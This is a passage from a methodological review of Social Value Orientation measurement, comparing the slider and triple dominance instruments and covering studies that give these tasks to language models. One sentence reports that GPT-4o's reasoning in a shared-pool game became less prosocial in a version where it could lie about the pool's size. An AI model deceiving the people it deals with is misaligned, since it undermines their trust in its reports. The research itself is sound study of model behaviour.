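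- **The incentives.** State what a point was worth, how many decisions counted and how many people received money. Do this separately for the SVO items and for any game, since a study can pay for one and not the other.
- **The game.** Give the full payoffs, the order of the tasks and the time between them. If participants stated their expectations, say whether they did so before or after choosing.

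Researchers who draw conclusions about individuals should also retest at least some of them. Published test-retest correlations for the slider over about a week range from 0.35 to 0.92, so researchers can't assume that any one published figure applies to their own sample.

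## What the four types hide

Researchers often report a type instead of an angle. Many merge the four types into two, prosocial and "proself", because altruists and competitors are rare, as de Matos Fernandes and colleagues note. But people with the same label can want quite different things, and the label someone gets depends partly on the instrument.

### Two kinds of prosocial

A joint-gain maximiser can score 37.09° on the slider and an inequality minimiser scores 37.48°, but their answers differ. In item 4, which runs from 85/15 to 50/100, the joint-gain maximiser chooses 50/100 because the total rises from 100 to 150, while the inequality minimiser chooses 63/68. In item 5 the total is always 150, so the joint-gain maximiser has no reason to prefer any option and can keep 100/50, while the inequality minimiser chooses 75/75. The joint-gain maximiser is more generous in item 4 and less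 generous in item 5, and the averages come out almost equal.

The secondary items better separate people who want the largest total from people who want equality. Item 7 runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 70 for oneself and 100 for the other. Someone who wants the largest total picks 70/100, which adds up to 170, and so gives up 30 and ends up with less than the other person. Someone who wants equality picks 81/81, which adds up to 162.

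Murphy and colleagues analysed the secondary items for 79 people who had made consistently prosocial choices. They put 54% nearer to equality and 45% nearer to joint gain, with one person exactly in between. The most common pattern was perfect joint-gain maximisation, at 29%. But they also report a median of 0.571 on the index, where 0 is pure equality and 1 is pure joint gain. A median above 0.5 means that more than half were nearer to joint gain, so one of these figures is probably the wrong way round. The split was close to even, but it isn't clear which group was larger.

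The Dutch panel may have leaned more towards equality. In the first wave, people kept an average of 68.7 and gave 54.6 in item 4. If the third of the sample with individualistic or competitive scores all chose 85/15, the rest would have averaged roughly 61/74, which is close to the equal split and far from 50/100. However, that average could also come from a mixture of the two motives.

There are also people in between. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of models of social preferences, describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller that sorted people with a curved utility function:

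U = (s × own^r + (1 − s) × other^r)^(1/r)

Here s is the share of weight on the chooser's own payoff and r is the curvature. When r is 1, the formula is the straight-line one. As r falls, the lower of the two payoffs matters more, until it is the only one that counts. The table shows the estimates for the three groups and the choices and scores they imply on a continuous slider.

| Group | s | r | Choice in item 7 | SVO angle |
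|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 100/50 | 13° |
| Weakly Rawlsian | 0.654 | −0.350 | about 84/77 | 33° |
| Weakly utilitarian | 0.576 | 0.669 | 70/100 | 37° |

"Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, means concerned for whoever has least. The Rawlsian and utilitarian groups are both prosocial on the slider and only 4° apart, but in item 7 the Rawlsian group keeps slightly more than it gives the other person, while the utilitarian group chooses the most generous option.

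In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 12, a joint-gain maximiser always cooperates, because cooperating adds 4 to the total whatever the partner does. An inequality minimiser instead copies the move they expect from the partner, because matching moves give equal payoffs. A wish for equality could also explain why contributions rose with expectations in Bilancini and colleagues' public goods game, which a fixed α doesn't explain.

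### The missing competitors

Liu and colleagues compared the slider with the triple dominance measure in 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions. They could classify 6,672 people with the triple dominance measure, and 13.7% of those were competitive. With the slider, only 2.7% of the full sample were competitive. The two instruments gave the same label to 69.6% of the people classified by both. Liu and colleagues put the realistic ceiling for agreement at about 80%, because people also change type when they retake the same test.

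| Slider label | Prosocial on triple dominance | Individualistic on triple dominance | Competitive on triple dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| Individualistic | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| Competitive | 13 | 13 | 166 |

The triple dominance measure classified 913 people as competitive, but the slider classified only 18% of them that way. It classified most of them as individualists and 24% as prosocial.

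Liu and colleagues mainly blame the slider's items. Every triple dominance item has a separate competitive option, but only items 1 and 2 of the slider distinguish a competitor from an individualist. The answers fit this explanation, since people who were competitive on the triple dominance measure differed clearly from individualists on items 1 and 2, slightly on item 4, and not reliably on the other three.

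This can't be the full explanation, because a perfect competitor still scores −16.26° and is labelled correctly. The two measures also change labels at different values of α. A linear chooser is classed as competitive below −0.30 on the triple dominance measure, but only below −0.43 on the slider, so someone with an α of −0.35 is competitive on the first and individualistic on the second. At the upper boundary, the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.41, so someone with an α of 0.35 is prosocial on the triple dominance measure and individualistic on the slider.

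Different thresholds can produce only these two kinds of disagreement, which account for at most 1,179 of the 2,026 mismatches in the table. For example, 606 people were individualistic on the triple dominance measure but prosocial on the slider, a combination that an error-free linear chooser could never produce.

Ordinary mistakes probably also move many competitors into another category. The competitive range on the slider runs from −16.26° to −12.04°, which is narrower than the typical error of about 6° in one person's score. Since −16.26° is the lowest possible score, a competitor's mistakes can only raise their score. A competitor whose only mistake is picking 75/75 in item 5 scores −11.8° and is classified as an individualist. On the triple dominance measure, the same person could get three of the nine items wrong and still be classified as a competitor.

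The triple dominance measure may also overstate the number of competitors. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing a competitive option in every question could make people more competitive, or that people respond differently to three separate options than to options along a line. Without some effect of this kind, it is hard to explain why 215 people were competitive on one instrument and prosocial on the other. Neither 13.7% nor 2.7% is necessarily the true share of competitors.

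The choice of instrument matters more in some countries than in others. Agreement between the instruments ranged from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland. On the triple dominance measure, 3.3% of the Swedish sample and 31.0% of the South African sample were competitive.

Merging competitors with individualists also loses information about behaviour. In a 1975 experiment described by Liu and colleagues, the partner played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Prosocials and individualists learned to cooperate, but competitors didn't. This makes sense because an individualist earns more from lasting cooperation, while a competitor can't stay ahead of a partner who copies every move. Competitors were also less trusting when Liu and colleagues asked how many people out of 100 would return a lost wallet. Among participants classified with the triple dominance measure, the average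 answer was 41 for prosocials, 37 for individualists and 32 for competitors.

### What cutting the score costs

Even with a single instrument, a type contains less information than the angle it is based on. In the Dutch panel, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues found that the four types accounted for 81% of the variation in scores, and two types for 77%. Using four types instead of two added little because few people were altruistic or competitive.

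Losing 23% of the variation means that studies need more participants. If behaviour rises steadily with the angle, replacing the angle with two types would shrink a correlation of 0.239 to about 0.21, and a study would need about 175 people instead of 135 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Liu and colleagues also found that the slider angle predicted all four of their outcomes better than the types from either instrument. The outcomes were three measures of trust and one of "social mindfulness", which means leaving other people a choice, for instance by not taking the only green apple.

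Types are also somewhat less stable than angles. About 12% of the Dutch participants changed type from one month to the next, and those near the 22.45° boundary did so more often. The rate fell from 17% between the first two waves to 9% between the last two. Among people who took part in all six waves, agreement between their types was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the intraclass correlation of their angles was 0.78.

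De Matos Fernandes and colleagues conclude that category boundaries heavily affect stability. That seems too strong for a difference between 0.70 and 0.78, especially as the two statistics aren't directly comparable. The more serious problem is that a change of type is a poor guide to how much someone has changed. Someone who moves from 21° to 24° gets a new label, while someone who moves from 24° to 50° keeps the same one.

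### Caring differently when ahead and when behind

Using the full angle doesn't help if one weight can't describe the person in the first place. Economists often describe inequality aversion with a function that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0)

The number a is the dislike of being behind, often called envy, and b is the dislike of being ahead, often called guilt. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, so the function can be split into two cases:

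- **Ahead:** U = (1 − b) × own + b × other, so α = b/(1 − b).
- **Behind:** U = (1 + a) × own − a × other, so α = −a/(1 + a).

Suppose Nora has an a of 0.5 and a b of 0.25. Her α is 0.33 when she is ahead and −0.33 when she is behind. She would pay 33 cents to give a dollar to someone who has less than her, and 33 cents to take a dollar from someone who has more. Ben is a linear chooser whose α is 0.33 whether he is ahead or behind.

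Nora and Ben both score 7.82° on the slider, which classifies them as individualists, and both make seven prosocial choices on the triple dominance measure, which classifies them as prosocial. No option in the triple dominance measure gives the chooser less than the other person. Some slider options do, but on those lines people can always raise their own payoff by moving towards equality, so selfish and envious people both avoid that part of the line. The secondary items can show that Nora won't pay to help someone who is ahead of her, but not that she would pay to harm them.

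*The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) proposed the equality equivalence test, which measures the weight a chooser puts on another person's payoff, both when that person has more than the chooser and when they have less. For each case, the chooser compares an equal split with a series of unequal ones. The chooser's own payoff in the unequal option rises step by step, and the point at which they switch to it reveals the weight.

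Here is a version with ten choices and invented payoffs. The equal option is always 100/100.

| Own payoff in the unequal option | Nora, if the other gets 150 | Ben, if the other gets 150 | Nora and Ben, if the other gets 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | equal | equal | equal |
| 90 | equal | unequal | equal |
| 100 | equal | unequal | equal |
| 110 | equal | unequal | equal |
| 120 | unequal | unequal | unequal |

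Ben chooses 90/150 over 100/100. He gives up 10 so that the other person gains 50, but he won't give up 20, so his α when behind is between 0.2 and 0.4. Nora chooses 100/100 over 110/150. She gives up 10 to keep the other person from gaining 50, so her α is between −0.4 and −0.2. In the last column, both turn down an extra 10 that would cost the other person 50, but accept an extra 20.

The test gives a two-dimensional index, with one number for each position. It also sorts people into nine types, which *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, an experiment that uses the test, lists by name. They correspond to helping, harming or doing neither in each position:

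| | Harms when ahead | Neutral when ahead | Helps when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps when behind** | equality averse | kiss-up | altruistic |
| **Neutral when behind** | kick-down | selfish | maximin |
| **Harms when behind** | spiteful | envious | inequality averse |

A linear chooser can only be spiteful, selfish or altruistic, and no single α describes the other six types. "Altruistic" is also broader here than in SVO research, because it covers anyone who puts a positive weight on the other person's payoff both when ahead and when behind. The two largest groups in Bruhin and colleagues' sample would both count as altruistic, although when ahead, one would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar and the second would pay only 15. Like the four types, the nine types hide how large the weights are, so the two weights themselves are more informative.

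The test assumes that a person's concern depends only on whether they are ahead or behind, not on how far. Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to check this assumption in *How to elicit distributional preferences* and found that it generally holds. There is also some evidence that the results predict behaviour. In experiments spread over more than a year, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that people who were benevolent when ahead were more likely to return trust and contributed more to a public good. These preferences predicted behaviour better than any of the 21 other variables in the study. Holzmeister and Kerschbamer (2019) provide oTree software for running the test.

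### Nine to one, and still prosocial

In the newer version of their analysis, Stanley and colleagues report that most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weight their own about nine times as much. This seems at first to conflict with the slider results, in which more than half of most samples are prosocial. A linear chooser with an α of one ninth would score 7.82° and count as an individualist.

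Part of the answer is that nine to one is an average, not a typical person's ratio. It covers 30 of the 73 students, after Stanley and colleagues removed people with negative weights. Someone who puts almost no weight on the other person has a huge ratio, so a few such people can raise the average a lot. The same 30 students gave themselves 75.5% of the total weight on average, which is closer to three to one.

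The more important part is that the ratio leaves out the dislike of being ahead, which the best-fitting function measures separately. Across all 73 students, the average weights were 0.68 for own payoff, 0.05 for the other's payoff, 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt. If we ignore the function's exponents, we can combine these weights in the same way as in the Fehr–Schmidt function:

- **Ahead:** the weight on own payoff is 0.68 − 0.26 = 0.42 and the weight on the other's payoff is 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.31, so α is about 0.7.
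- **Behind:** the weights are 0.68 + 0.02 = 0.70 and 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so α is about 0.04.

Someone with these weights would score 28.6° on a continuous slider, which is prosocial. They would share generously with a stranger who has less than they do, but do almost nothing for one who has more. Stanley and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that "guilt" is better understood as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but not above it.

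This calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, but not what most people are like. There may be no student with the average weights, and exponents fitted to payoffs between 1 and 5 may not apply to payoffs between 15 and 100. When Stanley and colleagues simulated choosers with known weights, their estimates of each chooser's guilt correlated at only 0.60 with the true values, compared with 0.86 for the weight on the other's payoff.

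The same reasoning applies to their finding that a third of the students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, which they describe as a sign of spite or sadism. Suppose a student has a weight of −0.10 on the other's payoff and average values for everything else. When the student is ahead, the total weight on the other's payoff is −0.10 + 0.26 = 0.16, so the student would still pay about 38 cents to give a poorer stranger a dollar.

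Stanley and colleagues also ranked their 526 functions by a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The straight-line function behind SVO came 273rd, and the Fehr–Schmidt function, which replaces the weight on the other person with envy and guilt, came 292nd, so the replacement was no improvement in these data. The best function included the weight, envy and guilt, but a function that measures payoffs as gains or losses from a midpoint fit about half of the students better.

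### Who the other person is

In these instruments, the other person is usually an anonymous stranger, so the type describes how someone treats strangers. A person with an α of 0.5 towards strangers scores 37.09°, which is classed as prosocial. If their α towards someone who has just cheated them is −0.2, they score −7.82° when dividing money with that person, and this score is also correct even though it isn't prosocial.

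This kind of reciprocity can be hard to distinguish from inequality aversion. Someone who defects against a defector may want to punish the partner, or may only want to avoid ending up with less. An experiment can separate these motives by varying who chose the partner's earlier move. Half of the participants learn that the partner chose to keep the money, and the other half learn that a computer made the same choice for the partner. The payoffs are identical, so a person who cares only about payoffs should divide money the same way in both cases. If people leave the partner less when the partner chose, the weight they give the partner's payoff depends on the partner's behaviour as well as on who has more.

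The students in Stanley and colleagues' experiment met the same partners repeatedly and could see how likely they were to meet again. Some may have been generous to get something back, and others may have been retaliating. The fitted weights can't separate these motives from concern about the payoffs themselves.

### The case for keeping types

The best practical argument for reporting types is that it makes a new study easier to compare with decades of older ones. Many older results, especially those from the triple dominance measure, exist only as types. But the comparison is sound only if the studies use the same instrument. If researchers found 14% competitors with the triple dominance measure in the 1990s and 3% with the slider today, the change of instrument alone could explain the drop.

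A second argument for sorting people into types is that their scores cluster, but this is weak evidence that their underlying weights do. The scores in the Dutch panel had two clear peaks, near 8° and 35°, and Murphy and colleagues also found separate clusters. But the slider would produce peaks even if people's weights were spread evenly, because it gives linear choosers with quite different weights the same score.

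Better evidence comes from a 2023 study by Fehr and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues discuss. It used sliders that cover the full range of orientations and an algorithm to identify groups among the participants. This analysis found three groups that also appeared in repeat analyses: individualistic, altruistic and inequality averse. The result supports the idea of types, but not the traditional four, since people who want equality form a separate group and no competitive group appears. However, the participants were Swiss, and few people in Switzerland score as competitors on either instrument, so a fourth group might appear elsewhere.

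In a separate experiment by Stanley and colleagues, 83 people predicted the choices of computer-controlled players. A model with continuous weights matched their predictions better than more than 15,000 models with a few fixed types. This suggests that people don't sort others into a few types, but the people making the choices could still fall into groups.

Liu and colleagues recommend the triple dominance measure for researchers who need types, particularly where competitors are common or are the subject of the study. They recommend the slider for studies of how prosocial people are, where the angle can be used directly.

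## Giving the slider measure to a language model

The slider's paper form is already text, so a researcher can give it to a language model almost unchanged. The prompt lists an item's nine payoff pairs, the model replies with a number from 1 to 9, and the replies to the six items give an angle. Any model that can follow the instructions will get a score, but it is harder to tell whether the score describes a preference, partly because the form leaves out things that a person in a laboratory would take for granted.

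### Who "you" and "the other" are

A person who reads "you" on the form knows who will get the money, but a model could take the word to mean itself, a character in the prompt or the user it works for. If the model takes "you" to mean a user it is negotiating for, 100/50 gives that user 100 and the other party 50, so choosing it may show loyalty rather than selfishness.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Marco Saponara and colleagues gave the slider to eight models with two versions of the instructions. One describes the model as a participant in a behavioural experiment who should make the choice it most prefers. The other describes it as an expert who predicts what a participant would choose. The first comes closer to measuring the model's own preference, but a model playing a participant may still answer as a typical person would.

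Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, show that a model's role can greatly change how much money it offers. They had models divide a pot of money in a dictator game, either as Player A, who decides the division, or as an adviser to Player A. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% of the pot as an adviser but about 51% as Player A. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% as an adviser and about 45% as Player A. OLMo 2 offered roughly half in both roles.

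The choice of the other person needs the same care. In one of Cook and colleagues' printed prompts, the model divides $510 with the user. Developers train models to help users, so a generous offer to the user is weak evidence of how the model would treat a stranger. *Social Priors* (2026) separates these cases by comparing how much a model values helping the user, a third party, itself or no one in particular. For a score comparable with human ones, the other person should be an anonymous participant with no choices to make.

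### What a point is worth

People can spend what they earn in an experiment, but language models have no natural counterpart to reward, as Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) point out in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*. A model that gives away 50 points loses nothing it could have used, so its answers most resemble a person's answers about hypothetical money. They may also be closer to a view about how someone ought to choose.

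A researcher could make the points useful, for example by making them a computing budget that the model needs to finish a job. But a model that cares only about the user who set the job would then have a reason to keep the points, so a low score still wouldn't show selfishness.

Even the name of the unit can change how generous a model is. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) found in *Benevolent Dictators?* that Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when dividing "BTC" than when dividing "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency.

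### Sampled answers and option probabilities

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens. Before each one, it calculates a score u for every token it could write next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j

τ is called the temperature, and a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this sampling rule is exactly the logit model that economists use for human choices. The gap between the scores of two answers takes the place of the difference in utility. Researchers have to estimate that difference for people, but they can sometimes read the score gap directly from a model.

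A researcher can collect answers by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, or by reading the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 from a single run. At the same temperature, both methods estimate the same probabilities, but counting adds sampling error. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, the estimate from 100 replies will usually fall between 40% and 60%.

Researchers can't always read the probabilities, because some companies don't provide them and others provide only the few highest. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each digit depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so researchers need many runs even when the probabilities are available. These runs need a temperature above zero, because at zero the model always gives its most probable answer, and a 51% preference looks the same as a 99% preference.

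With either method, the layout of the question can still influence the answer. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments and found that moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, so the effect became visible only when two options were almost equally good. On the slider, neighbouring options are almost equally good for most choosers, so position could easily affect the answers.

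### A plausible score from position alone

Suppose a model ignores the payoffs and always gives the same number. With the options in their published order, it gets these results:

| Answer to every item | Mean own / mean other | SVO angle | Category | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first option) | 78.3 / 66.7 | 30.5° | prosocial | 32.9 |
| 5 (middle option) | 80.3 / 62.8 | 22.9° | prosocial | 32.9 |
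| 9 (last option) | 81.7 / 58.3 | 14.7° | individualistic | 32.7 |

All three angles are ordinary human scores. The other six positions give angles between those of the first and last options, and none of the nine positions gives a vector length above 33, so a cut-off of 35 would catch any model that answers purely by position. Always picking the first or last option also produces contradictory rankings, which the transitivity check would catch.

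A model that answers by position only some of the time is harder to detect. For example, a linear chooser with an α of 0.2 scores 7.8°. If it instead took the first option on item 4, its answer there would change from 85/15 to 50/100 and its score would rise to 28.6°, which would reclassify it from individualist to prosocial. The answers would still pass both checks, because the vector length would be 41.8 and the ranking would be transitive.

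Reversing the options exposes this. The same model would then pick 85/15 in item 4 and score 7.8°. A model that always picks the first option would drop from 30.5° to 14.7°. This change is surprisingly small for six answers that all moved to the opposite end of the line, because the first option is more generous in some items and less generous in others, so the effects partly cancel. The researcher should therefore compare the two orders item by item as well as by angle.

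Averaging the two orders doesn't correct for a model that always picks the first option. Its average allocation gives an angle of 22.6°, which is just inside the prosocial range and could be mistaken for a real prosocial preference.

### Eight models tested in 2026

Saponara and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and the 27B and 9B versions of Qwen 3.5. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the first token. Their method has four steps:

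1. Read the probability of each of the nine options in an item, and rescale these so that they add up to one.
2. Multiply the probabilities across the six items to get the probability of every possible set of answers. There are 9⁶, or 531,441, of these sets.
3. Calculate the angle for each set and round it to a whole degree.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sets that have the same angle.

The result is a distribution of angles for each model. This uses more information than a single score, but it has two limitations. Saponara and colleagues had access to only the five most probable tokens, so at least four of the nine options in every item were treated as having zero probability. The distribution also includes every set of answers, even those with a short vector or a contradictory ranking.

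On average, models scored higher when instructed to predict a participant's choice than when instructed to choose for themselves. Most shifts were fairly small, but with the options in their published order, GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial.

Reversing the options lowered the scores on average, most clearly for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano. A bias towards early options would have this effect, because always choosing the first option gives a higher angle in the published order than in the reversed one. GPT-5.4's score rose, so if position explains its shift too, the model must have favoured later options.

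All the average scores lay between 8° and 37°, the most common scores in the human sample. Every purely positional pattern also scores within this range, so an average there is no evidence that a model weighed the payoffs.

### No detected link with the models' own play

Saponara and colleagues also checked whether the scores matched how the models played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of a shared pot and the other player 25%. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. If nobody takes in six turns, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 in the "fair-end" version.

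Without any information about SVO, the models played very differently from each other. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 31B and the smaller Qwen model took the pot at almost every turn. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version, while GPT-5.4 took from the third turn onwards.

The researchers found no relationship between a model's average slider score and how long its games lasted. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with only eight models a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to stand out from chance. Passing also depends on what a model expects the other player to do, and the scores changed with the order of the options. Still, the result means that nobody should use these slider scores to predict how the models will play.

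### Giving models human profiles

The same models played more like people when the prompt contained a human SVO profile. Saponara and colleagues took 56 sets of slider answers from a human experiment with 164 participants in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game. They put each set into the prompt, asked the model to act accordingly, and weighted the results by how common each set was among the participants.

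The fit is the average gap between the models' and the participants' probabilities of taking the pot. Adding the profiles reduced the gap from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The smallest gaps, about 0.1, came from Qwen 3.5 27B in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game. But the fit was poor to begin with, and even with the profiles, only these two models did better than a coin toss at every turn in the zero-end game, compared with five of the eight in the fair-end game.

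More prosocial profiles generally led to more passing. At the third turn of the fair-end game, the fitted probability of taking was 70% for a profile with an angle of 7.8° and 35% for one with an angle of 37.1°.

The last turn of that game gives a cleaner test, because the player no longer has to guess what the other will do. Taking gives the player 180 and the other player 60, while passing gives each 140. Passing therefore lowers the player's payoff by 40 and raises the other's by 80, so a linear chooser passes if α is above 0.5. A linear chooser who scored 7.8° has an α of at most 0.41 and should always take. The fitted probability of taking is only 54% at that angle, and it falls to 33% at 37.1°. The models took less often at the higher angle, as expected, but followed the profiles loosely, at least when all eight are pooled.

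The prompts also stated each profile's angle and category, so a model could have reacted to the word "prosocial" without working anything out from the six choices. Leaving out the label would show how much the choices contribute. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit in the fair-end game despite doing badly on a comprehension test about the payoffs, which is a reason to suspect that models didn't work through the payoffs.

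### An earlier test with assigned values

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, had already used the slider with eight older models to test whether a model could act on values that a prompt assigned to it. Each model first described a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive values, then answered the six items as that person. In half of the conditions, it also stated a goal for the task before answering. The researchers ran each test ten times.

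GPT-4 came closest to the assigned values overall, followed by Claude. The other models performed similarly to each other. Nearly all models did well with prosocial values and worse with competitive ones. Stating a goal first helped ChatGPT consistently, but not GPT-3.5.

Small differences in score are hard to interpret because a model could get a better result by making a few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how far a model's angle was from a target of 57.15° for altruists, 45° for prosocials, 0° for individualists and −12.04° for competitors. The altruist and competitor targets are category boundaries, not the scores of consistent choosers. A perfect altruist scores 61.39°, which is 4.2° from the target. An individualist who picks 85/85 in item 1 misses the individualist target by 7.8°, and someone who always chooses the most equal option misses the prosocial target by 7.5°.

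The published example conversation shows a more basic problem. In item 1, a model with altruistic values should pick 85/85, but the model picked 85/50 and explained that this gave 85 to the other person and 50 to itself, which swaps the two numbers. From the angle alone, this mistake would look like a lack of concern for the other person.

### Equal splits in dictator games

Several studies have used the simpler dictator game, and they mainly found that models tend to split the money equally. Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most offered about half the pot as Player A. The exceptions were Gemma 3, which offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

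A single weight α can't explain an equal split. Each dollar given away costs the chooser a dollar, so a linear chooser gives everything if α is above 1 and nothing if it is below. If a model always splits equally, its choices reflect either a preference for equality or a rule. If it also chose the most equal option on every slider item, it would score 37.5°, which the tangent formula would wrongly convert into an α of 0.77.

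Cook and colleagues also estimate that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do, but this is less certain than the equal splits. They use the Fehr–Schmidt function with a logit error model, which has three unknowns: the dislike of being behind (a), the dislike of being ahead (b) and the sensitivity to utility (λ). When every dollar given costs a dollar, the probabilities depend only on λ(2b − 1) and λ(1 + 2a). The function therefore predicts exactly the same offers with b = 1, a = 0.5 and λ = 10 as with b = 0.75, a = 0 and λ = 20, so we can't tell from the offers alone which set of numbers is right.

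The equal splits were also easy to disrupt. In one version, Cook and colleagues replaced the two players with a currency trader and an institutional buyer but kept the payoff structure. Offers moved towards zero, and reached zero for both Llama 4 models. A result from a game about sharing may therefore not apply to a trading task with the same payoffs. This doesn't necessarily make the models inconsistent, since a person might also share with a stranger in an experiment but not with a bank.

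Einwiller and colleagues tested smaller changes. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each one ten times on eight models. They then varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the amount and the unit. The most common result was again an equal split, whereas people give away about 28% on average. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Mixtral varied much more, and Gemini's answers changed a lot with subtle differences in wording.

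Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on most models' scores. Longer prompts taken from real products sometimes changed the scores a lot. DeepSeek's system prompt, for example, made Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini more generous too. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular system prompt, and a company that adds its own instructions would have to measure again.

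### Two looser uses of SVO

Some studies assign an SVO angle in the prompt without measuring anyone's preferences. Slumbers and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in a game about maintaining a settlement on Mars. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, did it for the leaders of groups that share a limited resource. The results therefore show how models act on a description of someone's values.

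The assigned angle may also mean something different from a slider score. Faulkner and colleagues assign altruistic leaders angles from 57.15° to 90° and competitive ones angles from −12.04° to −45°. The inner limits are the slider's category boundaries, but the outer limits, 90° and −45°, are directions of ideal preferences that no slider score can reach. If we treat all the assigned angles as directions, a leader at 60° has an α of 1.73 and would score 52.9° on the slider, which is in the prosocial category. Leaders in about 30% of the altruistic range and a third of the competitive range would get a different label on the slider.

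The other approach is to label a model's written reasoning. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had six models play games in which a group takes money from a shared pool, and had people classify 360 samples of the models' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. In some versions, one player has more power than the others. When GPT-4o was the powerful player, its reasoning was 90% prosocial in one version and 50% in another where it could also lie about the size of the pool.

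With ten samples per condition, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The labels also don't measure how much weight a player gives to others' payoffs. A player who leaves money in the pool to grow may be thinking of the group or of their own later income, and the reasoning can sound cooperative either way.

### Do models recognise the items?

The slider measure has been public since 2011, and its payoffs appear in many papers and programs. A model that recognises them might answer as it thinks participants usually do, or as it thinks a good person should. Neither Saponara and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report testing whether models do this, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

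When Cook and colleagues asked models to explain their dictator game offers, they found references to the research literature in the answers. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 offered almost nothing, expecting the other player to accept "something rather than nothing". Both explanations fit the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. In the game the models were playing, Player A keeps the whole pot after a rejection, so Player A doesn't need the offer to be accepted. The models seem to have matched the question to a well-known game and reasoned about that game instead.

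The currency version of the game also suggests that recognizing a game affects what models offer. Cook and colleagues concluded from the models' reasoning that the new setting worked partly because it led the models away from the literature. But the new setting also changed who the other party was, so we can't tell from the drop in offers how much recognition contributed. Slumbers and colleagues chose their Mars game partly because little had been written about it.

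A researcher can test whether a model recognizes the slider measure by showing it the first item and asking for the payoffs in the next one, or for the angle that separates prosocial from individualistic. A model is unlikely to guess 22.45° without having seen it. Recognition matters only if it affects the answers, so the more useful test is to change the payoffs in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the answers change.

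Another option is to change the payoffs in a way that should change the model's choice. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game in which the other player gets only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. With $100 to divide, a model that prefers equal payoffs should give up $80, which leaves both players with $20. A linear chooser should give up nothing unless α is above 4. A model that gives up $50 by default keeps $50 and leaves the other player with $12.50, which fits neither preference.

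### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Slider, with assigned values | ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude, and 13B versions of LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala |
| Einwiller and colleagues | Dictator game | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mixtral 8x7B |
| Cook and colleagues | Dictator game | Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, three Phi 4 models, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick |
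| Saponara and colleagues | Slider and centipede game | GPT-5.1, three GPT-5.4 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and 9B |

In the newest study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave SVO-type items to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B as part of a set of 15 instruments. They combined the answers into one estimate per model instead of reporting slider angles.

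None of these studies reports slider scores for the strongest models of late 2026, which usually reason before they answer. Results from models with reasoning turned off may not apply to these models. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, reasoning models consistently gave more in a dictator game when the researchers induced sadness, while models that answered directly reacted less consistently.

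### A testing protocol

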